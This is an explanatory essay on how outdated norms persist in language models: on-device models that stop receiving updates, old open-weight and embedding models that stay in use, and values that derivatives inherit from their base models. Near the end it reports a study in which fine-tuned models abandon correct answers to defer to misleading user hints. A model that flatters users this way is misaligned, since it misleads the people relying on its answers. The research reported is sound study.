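Apple delivers its model with the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model on an iPhone changes when the owner installs iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. An app can't keep using the older version after an update, as an Apple engineer confirmed in *For Model Control & Metadata*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The owner can keep the older version by not installing the update, but then every app on the phone that uses the model stays on that version.

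Apple expects users of the same app to have different models on their phones. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* includes sample code that gives one prompt to phones with iOS 26.4 or later and another to phones with earlier versions. Two people using the same app may get answers from different models with different instructions.

Windows also comes with a model, Phi Silica, on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for running AI. Microsoft updates the model separately from the rest of Windows and released new versions in April, May and June 2025, though these updates may change only the software around the weights. They install automatically, but only on PCs that already have the latest general Windows update. Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that owners can't remove Phi Silica.

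On Android, a system service called AICore manages one copy of Gemini Nano for all the apps on a phone. It downloads a new version in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. Google can therefore change the model without waiting for the next version of Android. In July 2026, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* listed the Pixel 9 under the second version of Gemini Nano, and by November Google had moved it to the third.

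App developers can also supply their own weights, either inside the app or as a separate download. A 2026 talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference presented this as the Android option for developers who want more control than the shared model gives them. The developer can keep the same model for as long as the app works. If the developer abandons the app, neither Apple nor Google will replace its model.

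Cars, toys and appliances often run on firmware, which is software the maker installs in the device's own memory. To change a model stored there, the maker normally has to prepare and test new firmware for that product, then send it over a network or have a dealer install it. A model with 3 billion weights takes up about 1.5 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, which is a large download for a car on a mobile connection. On an isolated network, such as one in a factory or on a ship, somebody has to carry the new weights in and install them. Models in these devices and networks are the most likely to stay unchanged, because somebody has to plan and pay for each replacement separately.

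### Adapters that fit only one model

Some apps need a local model to do something it does poorly, such as writing in a particular style. A developer can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights unchanged. Microsoft (2025) built a teaching app, Microsoft Learning Zone, with adapters for its local model Phi Silica, training only about 1% of the model's parameters.

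An adapter adjusts the calculations of one particular set of weights, so it may not work with another. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* required developers to train a separate adapter of about 160 megabytes for each version of the training toolkit, because each toolkit version matched particular versions of the system model. A developer whose users had three versions of the model needed three adapters.

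Apple has since dropped support for custom adapters, starting with "OS 27". It said so in another forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, after a developer whose apps use adapters asked when the toolkit for the new system would be released. An iPhone owner who depends on a feature built with an adapter now has a reason to stay on iOS 26, which means keeping the older model for everything else too.

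In *Adapter Problem*, an Apple engineer told alex_und3r that the alternatives were to use the base model already on the device or to supply one's own model. Developers who choose the base model will get Apple's updates. Those who supply their own will have to replace it themselves, and some probably won't. The change frees Apple from supporting old adapters, but it may leave more old models in apps.

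Each ready-made function that Google offers app developers, such as summarising, adds a small adapter to Gemini Nano (InfoQ, 2025). Moving a phone to a new version of Nano may therefore also mean preparing and testing several adapters, which adds to the work of updating older phones.

Retraining an adapter does not necessarily update its norms, because a developer can reuse the same examples from 2025 for every new base model. Those examples will pull each model toward the same way of writing. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* warns developers about outdated training data and mentions gender stereotypes, which a model could amplify into sexist language. Microsoft also advises developers to monitor an adapted model for performance changes, including those from "shifts in user behavior", and to retrain the adapter if necessary.

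### What stops the updates

The simplest reason a phone's model stops getting updates is that the maker stops supporting the operating system. The model then usually stays as it was at the last update, even if the phone still works. A device can also stop getting new models while it still gets security updates.

Google promised seven years of updates for recent Pixel phones. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google's 7-year Pixel promise* pointed out that the Pixel 9, then less than two years old, still had the second version of Gemini Nano. Google hadn't explained whether the obstacle was technical or commercial. The phone got the third version within months, so the complaint was partly premature. But Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold7 and the Xiaomi 17 still had the second version in November, and their owners can't update it themselves.

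Memory is one limit. Google's newest set of features, Gemini Intelligence, requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory and Gemini Nano 3 or later, according to Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. Only seven phones had Nano 4 when Android Authority published *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) in August, and Google's November list had the same seven.

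A device with less memory doesn't necessarily have older norms. Until 2026 Apple used one model on all supported devices. Now, as an Apple employee explained in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, the most powerful devices can run a larger model and the rest run a smaller one. Apple trained both from a common starting point in 2026, so the smaller model may be less capable without being more dated. Whether an old device's norms stay current depends on whether its maker keeps training new models that fit it, which costs money and sells few new phones.

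Other devices lose their connection. When American mobile networks shut down 3G in 2022, many older cars lost features that depended on it. A car with a local model could have kept its assistant after such a shutdown, but it could not have received a new one over the air. Some updates to medical devices also need official approval before release. Updates to cars can need it too if they affect functions that regulators have approved, though an update to an assistant that only answers questions is less likely to.

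Device makers can also go out of business. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Moxie depended on a language model on remote servers, so the company warned that the robot would stop working. With a local model, it could have kept talking to children for years, with nobody to correct what it told them. Parents whose children had become attached to the robot would probably have preferred that, and it might have been the better outcome for the first few years.

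Finally, some owners decline updates. They may lack storage, worry that an update will slow the device down, or like the features as they are.

### Twelve years with one device

A phone's support period is fairly close to its useful life. Google promises seven years of support for a Pixel, and its conditions for Gemini Intelligence require six years of security updates. Many people replace a phone sooner, though they may sell the old one or give it to a relative.

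Cars last much longer. S&P Global Mobility put the average age of cars and light trucks in the United States at 12.8 years in 2025. That is the age of vehicles still on the road, so many will be much older when they are scrapped. The US National Association of Home Builders estimated in 2007 that refrigerators last about 13 years and dishwashers about nine. There seems to be no comparable figure for toys. Their working lives must vary widely, since a child may lose interest in a toy within a month or pass it on to a younger brother.

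Suppose somebody buys a device at the start of 2026 with a model whose training text ends in 2025. The maker supports the device for five years and the owner uses it for 12, so nobody updates the model for the last seven years, from the start of 2031 until 2038. The table uses the invented figures from earlier, in which a norm moves 2 points a year and every new model starts 5 years behind it. Each replacement model's training text ends a year before the maker delivers the model.

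| What the maker does during support | Age of the newest text in 2038 | Gap in 2038 | Average gap over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes security faults but keeps the model | 13 years | 34 points | 22 points |
| Replaces the model every year, but stops in 2028 | 11 years | 30 points | 18.5 points |
| Replaces the model once, in 2031 | 8 years | 24 points | 16 points |
| Replaces the model every year until 2031 | 8 years | 24 points | 14.5 points |

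A maker could keep its promise of five years' support without ever replacing the model a device was sold with, because security updates don't normally include a new model. Laws that set a minimum support period have the same weakness.

The timing of the last replacement matters more than the number of replacements. One new model at the end of support lowers the average gap by about 6 points, while five yearly replacements lower it by 7.5. If norms move steadily, a maker that can afford only one new model for an old product should therefore deliver it as late as possible. If norms reverse, an older model may be closer to current norms.

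So far, most local language models are in phones and PCs, which makers update more often than other devices. The gap between how long people use a model and how long its maker updates it will grow if makers put these models into cars and appliances and keep supporting those products for only a few years.

### Assistants that run on servers

Voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri, depended heavily on their makers' servers, and staff wrote many of the replies. In April 2015 a man posted a video in which the new Russian version of Siri answered a question about nearby gay clubs with "I'd blush if I could". The video went online at a weekend, and by Wednesday Apple had said that the reply came from a bug it had since fixed (The Moscow Times, *Apple Teaches Russian Siri to Tolerate Gay People*, 2015). Apple often dealt with improper replies in this way. When Siri gave an obscene definition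 of "mother" from a dictionary, Reisinger (2018) expected that Apple might remove it from every device with Siri.

The same phrase was Siri's standard answer to sexual insults. In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used it as the title of a report on gender bias in technology. In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, criticised the assistants' "hardwired subservience", which she said influences how people speak to female voices and sets a model for how women respond to requests. Apple changed the reply, so that a user who called Siri a "slut" heard "I won't respond to that", according to City AM's *Apple rewrote Siri to 'deflect' feminism and #MeToo questions*.

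Because Siri ran on a server, Apple could make such a change for all users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But Siri was already using the phrase in 2015, so it had lasted at least four years even though Apple could have corrected it in a day. Even when an assistant runs on a server, somebody has to notice that a reply is out of date and decide to change it.

Corrections to a local model usually take longer to reach people. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an iPhone's AI summary of its news alerts had falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. In late January 2025 Apple released iOS 18.3, which switched off the summaries for news apps. Owners who didn't install that version kept getting them. This was a factual error, but fixing offensive summaries would have required the same kind of update.

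Developers can shorten the delay by keeping part of the system on a server. Apple suggests that an app can fetch its latest prompt when it starts and store a copy for offline use. A developer could then add an instruction about a changed norm within hours without changing the model, though only devices that go online would receive it.

When a company can change every user's assistant at once, it also decides for all of them how the assistant should behave. TheWrap's *Apple Reprogrammed Siri to 'Deflect' Questions on #MeToo and Feminism (Report)* describes internal Apple guidelines that told staff to make Siri "guarded" and neutral on controversial subjects. Asked whether it was a feminist, Siri had said that it didn't know, but it began saying that all humans should be treated equally. Few people would object to the new answer, but Apple chose it for everyone. The people who lost GPT-4o when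 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT objected on similar grounds to a change they cared about much more.

Running a model on one's own device can protect people from such changes, but often doesn't, because Apple, Google and Microsoft can all replace the models they supply. Owners have real control only over a copy that no company can update, and they must then accept whatever norms it has.

### Looking for dated norms in a device

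There seems to be no published case of dated norms in a language model running on a phone, car or appliance. The Siri replies come closest, but people wrote them for a server. Microsoft's warning about sexist language concerns what an adapter could do, and Microsoft reports no case of it happening.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. These models have been in phones for only about three years, so few of them are old. Their privacy also hides mistakes, since only the phone's owner sees a suggested reply that never leaves the phone. The makers publish little that would help in assessing the problem. Apple has native speakers test its models for sensitive content in each supported language, which should catch some dated usage before release, but neither its 2026 description of the models nor Microsoft's card for Phi Silica gives a training cutoff. Microsoft also publishes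 no evaluation results for Phi Silica.

Researchers could find out more without the companies' help. Three versions of Gemini Nano are in use on Android, and an app can check which one a phone has. They could give all three versions the same requests, such as rewriting a message to a colleague on parental leave or suggesting a reply to a wedding invitation from two men. The versions differ in more than age, so this wouldn't isolate the effect of age, but it would show whether people with older phones get noticeably more dated advice.

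## Why old open-weight models stay in use

Only whoever controls a computer can replace an open-weight model on it, whereas a phone maker can usually replace the model in a phone that still gets updates.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A downloaded model runs entirely on the user's computer, so its developer can't see who is using it or shut it off. The developer can delete the model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but this doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The developer can also sue people who break the licence, but has to find them first.

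Withdrawing an open-weight model can do little to stop its use. The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted it in August 2024, but other people soon uploaded copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked the models that appeared on the site over the following year by downloads. One copy came second and another came fifth. Together they had 3.5% of the downloads, more than the 2.8% of top-ranked DeepSeek-R1.

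Nobody can take an open-weight model away from the people who rely on it the way OpenAI took GPT-4o from its users. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment on the same weights, which they can't do with the early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer serves.

### Nothing tells users to upgrade

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files. A program normally loads a model by the repository's name, downloading the weights the first time and using the stored copy after that. If the developer put new weights in the same repository, the program could download them the next time it checked for changes, much as software that calls an alias moves to a new snapshot.

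Developers usually release each new model in its own repository. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B all have separate ones, so a program written for Llama 2 in 2023 still loads Llama 2, even if its programmer never thought about pinning a version.

A program can also request an exact revision of a repository's files. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 12% of projects do this, and reports the same pattern in its own data.

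Developers of ordinary software get more warning that a component is out of date. Most programs depend on libraries, which are packages of other people's code. Libraries have version numbers, so a tool can alert a developer that a project uses version 2 when version 5 is available. Models rarely have comparable numbers. Of the 539 models that Banyongrakkul and colleagues found in use, only 86 had any sign of a version in their names. A model's developer can link to a newer model on the old model's web page, but a program that loads the old model doesn't display that page.

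### Reasons to keep an old model

Many people would keep their old model even if reminded to replace it, because newer ones may not fit their hardware. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users run enormous models, but the typical download would fit on an old laptop. Several prominent Chinese developers, including Moonshot and MiniMax, publish almost nothing below 70 billion weights, according to a Hugging Face report summarized in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Alibaba and others still release small models, so people with limited hardware can replace an old model, but they have fewer new ones to choose from.

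Licences can also give people a reason to keep using an older model. Longpre and colleagues found that more models now require users to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading them. In a study by Banyongrakkul and colleagues, one developer replaced a model to avoid a licence agreement and the need for an account. A company whose lawyers have approved one model may prefer not to ask them to review another.

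Researchers need old models for comparison. To find out whether a new training method beats one from 2024, they have to try both on the same model, which is often the one in the original paper. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) found that 1.92% of AI papers from July and August 2026 mentioned Meta's Llama in their titles or abstracts, while 1.30% mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Llama's most popular versions date from 2024. A paper can mention a model without using it, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many papers use each model.

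The most common reason is probably that the old model still works. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) argues that downloads concentrate on older, stable models that companies have already built into their systems. Verint had to replace its hosted model before the provider retired it, but a company that runs its own copy can put off replacing it indefinitely.

### Projects add models more often than they remove them

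Banyongrakkul and colleagues measured how often developers change the models in their software. They examined 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects that were written mainly in Python and still active in 2025. They compared the open-weight models that each release loaded with those loaded by the next release. They started counting when a project adopted its first model, which left 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 projects.

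Models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, while libraries changed in 38.1%. About a third of the projects never changed a model. The table breaks down the 1,426 model changes and 14,413 library changes.

| Type of change | Share of model changes | Share of library changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removal | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Migration from one to another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Update to a newer version | Not measured | 38.9% |

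The difference between 14.4% and 38.1% probably exaggerates how rarely developers replace models. Version updates make up more than a third of library changes, and the researchers could hardly detect them for models, which lack version numbers. Most projects also use many more libraries than models, so at least one library is more likely to change between two releases.

Developers added 10.6 models for every one they removed, compared with about 1.6 for libraries, so old models tend to stay when new ones arrive. When the number of models in a project grew, it typically doubled.

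Adding a model doesn't necessarily bring in a newer one either. Developers most often added bert-base-uncased, a version of Google's BERT from 2018. The count of additions also includes new uses of a model the project already had.

Adding a newer model reduces the average gap only if it takes over work from an older one. Suppose a program uses a model from 2018 to sort customers' complaints, and its developers add a 2026 model to draft the replies. The replies may reflect fairly recent norms, but the program still uses the 2018 model to decide which complaints are urgent.

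Developers gave reasons for 328 of the 1,426 changes. In 37% of these they wanted a new function, and in 33% a better way to test or evaluate their software. One project, for example, added models to check how it handled text in nine African languages. Limits on computing power explained only 13% of the changes, but more than half of the migrations. In one migration, a developer replaced the speech recognition model whisper-small with whisper-tiny to save disk space. OpenAI released both in 2022, so the replacement was no newer.

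None of the researchers' categories concerns outdated language or attitudes. Developers didn't explain most changes, so some may have had such reasons without writing them down. But they did explain 29 of the 44 migrations, the changes most likely to remove an old model's norms.

The projects were more popular and active than most, so models in neglected software probably change even less. The researchers may also have missed some changes, because their method didn't detect models named only in a settings file. Companies' private code may follow a different pattern.

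### What the download figures show

Many of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face are old. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's August 2026 report found that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models of the year so far dated from 2022, and none were from 2026.

Some of those 13 are probably older. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site began storing creation dates on 2 March 2022, so no model can have an earlier date. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, came out in 2021. In these figures, "2022" most likely means "2022 or earlier".

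Text-generating models also still get downloads years after their release. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the most downloaded language models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. The table shows older models from that list, with Qwen3 8B for comparison.

| Model | Release | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 31.2 million |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | July 2023 | 15.5 million |
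| Llama 2 70B Chat | July 2023 | 4.9 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | December 2023 | 58.7 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | May 2024 | 31.3 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | July 2024 | 21.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 20.6 million |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63 million |

Older models have had longer to collect downloads, and lifetime totals don't show how many downloads are recent. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B had more than twice as many lifetime downloads as Qwen3 8B, which came out only nine months later.

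A download also doesn't mean that someone has started using a model. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including requests that retrieve only information about a file. A program that checks for changes whenever it starts can therefore add to the count each time.

Repeat downloads seem to make up most of the public total. Bourdois (2025), in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, recorded 45.4 billion downloads across the whole site by October 2025. Longpre and colleagues used internal data that counted each user at most once a day for each model, and found about 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, roughly a twentieth of the public figure.

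### Automated downloads and uncounted copies

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues found disproportionately many downloads of pre-2023 models even after removing these repeats. They blamed outdated software that keeps loading old models "without any meaningful usage". Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small Meta model called OPT-125M. A later version of the paper attributes only "many" of the downloads to such software.

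This explanation is plausible, especially since developers in Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study often added models for testing. But neither version includes an estimate of the share of downloads it accounts for. An automatic download can also be part of real use. For example, a company's server might download the same model every morning and use it to sort thousands of messages.

To exclude automated downloads, such as those made by tests, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that a better or more efficient version is usually available by then. This assumes that people switch when something better appears, which many may not do. The filter also removes real use of old models, so the remaining figures can't show how much people still rely on those models. An old model also counts as new if somebody uploads another copy, as happened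 with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Better evidence that people abandon old models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and measures the text they process in tokens. In Lambert and Brand's analysis of its monthly data on the ten most popular open models, Meta's share of the tokens processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

A share of zero means only that no Meta model was in the top ten, so some customers may still have used one. OpenRouter's customers, like Vercel's, can switch models unusually easily, so people who run their own copies may behave differently. Total downloads of Llama models rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, after Llama had left OpenRouter's top ten. Some of these downloads were of newer Llama models, and some were surely automated.

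Copies on private computers are the hardest to count. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment may register as a single download if an organisation copies a model to its own machines and never fetches it again. A hospital that downloaded Llama 2 in 2023 and has used it every day since to summarise patients' records would add one to the model's download total. An automatic test that fetched Llama 2 once a day for three years would add more than a thousand, even if nobody read its output.

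Download figures can therefore overstate the use of one old model and miss most of the use of another, so they can't provide the shares of use *wᵢ* needed to calculate an average gap for open-weight models.

### The norms in an embedding model

Most of the heavily downloaded old models don't hold conversations. Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models over a month in mid-2026. Models that generate text received 17.6% of the downloads, while models that compare, represent or rank text received about 28%. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, received 9.1%.

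It is an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. In this case, each vector has 384 numbers. Its makers trained it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so that related texts would get similar vectors. A program can then compare two texts by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

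The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions matter. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a result near 0 means the model treats the texts as unrelated.

An embedding model's similarity scores depend on its training data. The Hugging Face page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists about 1.17 billion training pairs, of which 726 million are Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018. The model's scores will therefore partly reflect what Reddit users wrote in those years.

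BERT, which accounts for 64% of the downloads of Google's models in Bourdois's data, reproduces old gender stereotypes. Google trained it to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books, and many later embedding models build on it. Its Hugging Face page includes a warning about biased predictions, with examples. When BERT completes a sentence about a man's job, its top five suggestions include carpenter and mechanic, while for a woman they are nurse, waitress, maid, prostitute and cook. Many people already considered such stereotypes outdated when Google released BERT in 2018.

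These associations could matter in screening job applicants. Suppose a recruiter receives 300 applications to manage a nursery and uses software to rank them by similarity to the job advertisement. She has time to read only the top 30. Two applicants have the same experience, but one mentions playing for a men's rugby team and the other for a women's team. If the training text rarely connected men with childcare, the man's application might score 0.61 and the woman's 0.63. If the 30th-highest score is 0.62, the recruiter never reads his application. She hasn't decided to reject men, and the software has produced nothing offensive that might alert her to the problem.

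An old embedding model can also cause a new assistant to give outdated answers. Many companies' assistants use an embedding model to search internal documents, then pass the closest matches to a language model that writes the answer. An employee might ask about leave for a "non-birthing parent", a phrase that was rare in the embedding model's training text. If the search returns an old maternity policy instead of the current parental leave policy, even the newest language model may base its answer on the old policy.

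The company can't correct the search by adding a line to a prompt, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 doesn't follow instructions. It has to change the search software or replace the embedding model. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so replacing the model means reprocessing every stored document. That is quick for 300 job applications, but the cost for an archive of 30 million documents may be a good reason to keep the old model.

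Other popular models apply norms more directly. Bourdois reports that in October 2025 the seventh most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a classifier that judges whether images are "not safe for work". Views about what belongs in a workplace vary and change, but the classifier's standard stays as it was at training. Users can't count on the publisher of a popular model to provide a newer one. Bourdois's list of the 50 most downloaded publishers includes 16 individuals, only six of whom released a new model in 2025.

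No study seems to have examined how an embedding model's age affects whom or what it ranks highly. A simple test would have all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and an embedding model from 2026 rank the same job applications, then rank them again after changing one detail at a time, such as a pronoun or a career break. Both models could run on an ordinary laptop. If their rankings barely differed, the huge number of downloads of old embedding models would be much less worrying.

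## How fine-tuned and distilled models inherit older norms

An old model's norms can also survive in newer models. Most developers start with an existing open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, then modify it and upload the result to Hugging Face under a new name. The upload date shows only when the model was last modified, so a model uploaded last week may still apply norms from several years ago.

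### What each method changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as a few thousand answers to customers. It can change every weight, but usually changes them only slightly. The new model learns the behaviour in the examples and mostly keeps the original model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. If a company fine-tunes a 2023 model on refund requests, the new model will probably follow current norms about refunds but keep the 2023 model's assumptions about parental leave.

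An adapter, like those in some phone apps, adds a small correction to the parent's frozen weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a common method called LoRA, which replaces each grid of weights *W*₀ with

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow grids of numbers learned in training, *r* is their width (called the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent model with all its norms.

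Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that developers fine-tuned from the same base. A simple version adds a fraction of each model's changes to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

The base's weights are θ₀, the fine-tuned models' weights are θ₁ and θ₂, and the fractions λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each model's change from the base to keep. Merging uses no new text, and weights that neither fine-tuned model changed stay as they were in the base. If both fractions are 0.5, the result is the average of the two models. If only one of them had learned a newer norm, the merged model gets that change at half strength, which may not be enough to alter its answers.

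Quantization stores each weight with less precision to save space. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, but each weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. Rounding can change some answers, but it can't give the model a newer norm. In the invented figures used earlier, a quantized copy uploaded two years after the original's release starts out 14 points behind.

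Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The two need not share any weights, and the student's pretraining text may be much more recent than the teacher's. But if a 2026 student learns to write letters from 10,000 letters by a 2023 model, it will pick up the 2023 model's conventions for a polite letter.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. That is 4.7 times the figure for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba counts more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it includes models on other sites.

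People also download derivatives in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues studied 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including image generators. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models' share fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

Longpre and colleagues report that 7% of downloads in their sample went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. But the shares they list for each method used in the second round add up to 16%, so the 7% figure may be too low or may cover a narrower group.

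### A family tree and a line of descent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and includes 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, have descendants. All 146 derivatives go back to one pretraining run, so they may share any norms the original learned from it, except those that later training removed.

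A line of models descended from Llama shows how far apart the dates can be. The last in the line are reward models, which score other models' answers so that developers can train those models to give better ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made these reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and published them on Hugging Face.

| Model | How its makers produced it | Published |
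|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta trained it on text up to December 2023 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta cut down the 8B model and trained the result partly to match larger Llama 3.1 models | September 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Meta post-trained Llama 3.2 3B to follow instructions | September 2024 |
| Reward models | Christian and colleagues trained adapters on pairs of better and worse answers | 2026 |

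The last models were uploaded in 2026, but the newest pretraining text behind them was already about two years old, because Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.2 as well.

### What a model card discloses

A model card is a developer's description of a model. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one, and that the median card was about 238 words long. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", so software probably wrote at least part of them.

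Hugging Face also stores structured information about each model. Laufer and colleagues list its fields, which include the creation date and tags that can name the parent model, but not a training cutoff. A reader can follow the tags back to the original model and look for a cutoff there, but only if every uploader along the way named the parent.

Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. For derivative models, they counted only the data used in the latest alteration, so a fine-tuned model could count as fully disclosed even if nobody outside the original developer had seen the pretraining text.

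A derivative can also lose its parent's written rules. About 15% of the derivatives that Laufer and colleagues studied had a different licence from their parent. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain sexually explicit uses, but Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often moved to one with no such rule. The derivative's page then no longer shows what the parent's developer considered unacceptable, though the derivative's weights may still reflect it.

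Model family trees may not show distillation. They link models through fine-tuning, adapters, merging and quantization, and Longpre and colleagues also count a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. A student model with its own weights can therefore appear to start a new family, even if an older model generated all the answers it learned from.

### Whether a base model's biases survive

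Researchers have long disagreed about how much a fine-tuned model inherits from its pretrained model. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the tasks people later train it for. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed et al., 2022) tested this hypothesis and concluded that cleaning up the pretrained model is not enough to prevent bias after fine-tuning.

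*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested whether fine-tuned models inherit bias from pretraining, using tasks such as identifying people's occupations from online biographies. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final models' bias. But editing the associations in that data changed behaviour only in models that had not been pretrained. Pretraining may therefore make a bias harder to correct even when pretraining isn't its main source.

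Other early results suggested that adapted models inherit biases from the original model. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases often remained after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found that gender bias also carried over when people adapted a model by prompting alone. This is less surprising, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

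Christian and colleagues tested this more recently by asking reward models to score possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

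The researchers then trained reward models from both families on identical data. The difference shrank only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs of answers, and this still didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. These results show that a base model's values can survive further training, but they cover only one-word answers and models of similar age, so they don't show that older values are especially durable.

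*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. The researchers trained different base models on each other's instruction data. The resulting models' biases resembled those of models with the same base more than those of models trained on the same instruction data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

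Some faults do come mainly from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading hints, such as a user's suggested answer, could make models abandon correct answers. Base models almost never did, but the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A model's tendency to defer to users may therefore be much newer than the views about families it expresses.

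### How far new training can overwrite old values

Whether a norm survives probably depends on whether the new examples address it and on the training method. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that these values persist through later stages of training. Developers often then train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this changes its values little because both answers in widely used datasets tend to express similar values. When the researchers increased the difference, this training could override the earlier values.

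Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how to remove a preference once a model has it. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of the answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, then tried to bring each version back to an even balance.

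A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored balance in all 11 models when between 40% and 60% of the new examples came from each side. Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, mostly left the original leaning in place when the new examples were balanced. The most partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. With methods that included reinforcement learning, some models stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture of examples.

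Later training can also reverse a model's preference without erasing the old one. Liu and colleagues scaled down the last weight change in models whose later training had reversed their original leaning. Those trained in two stages returned to their earlier side on 48% to 59% of the questions tested. When both stages had trained a model toward the same side, almost no answers changed.

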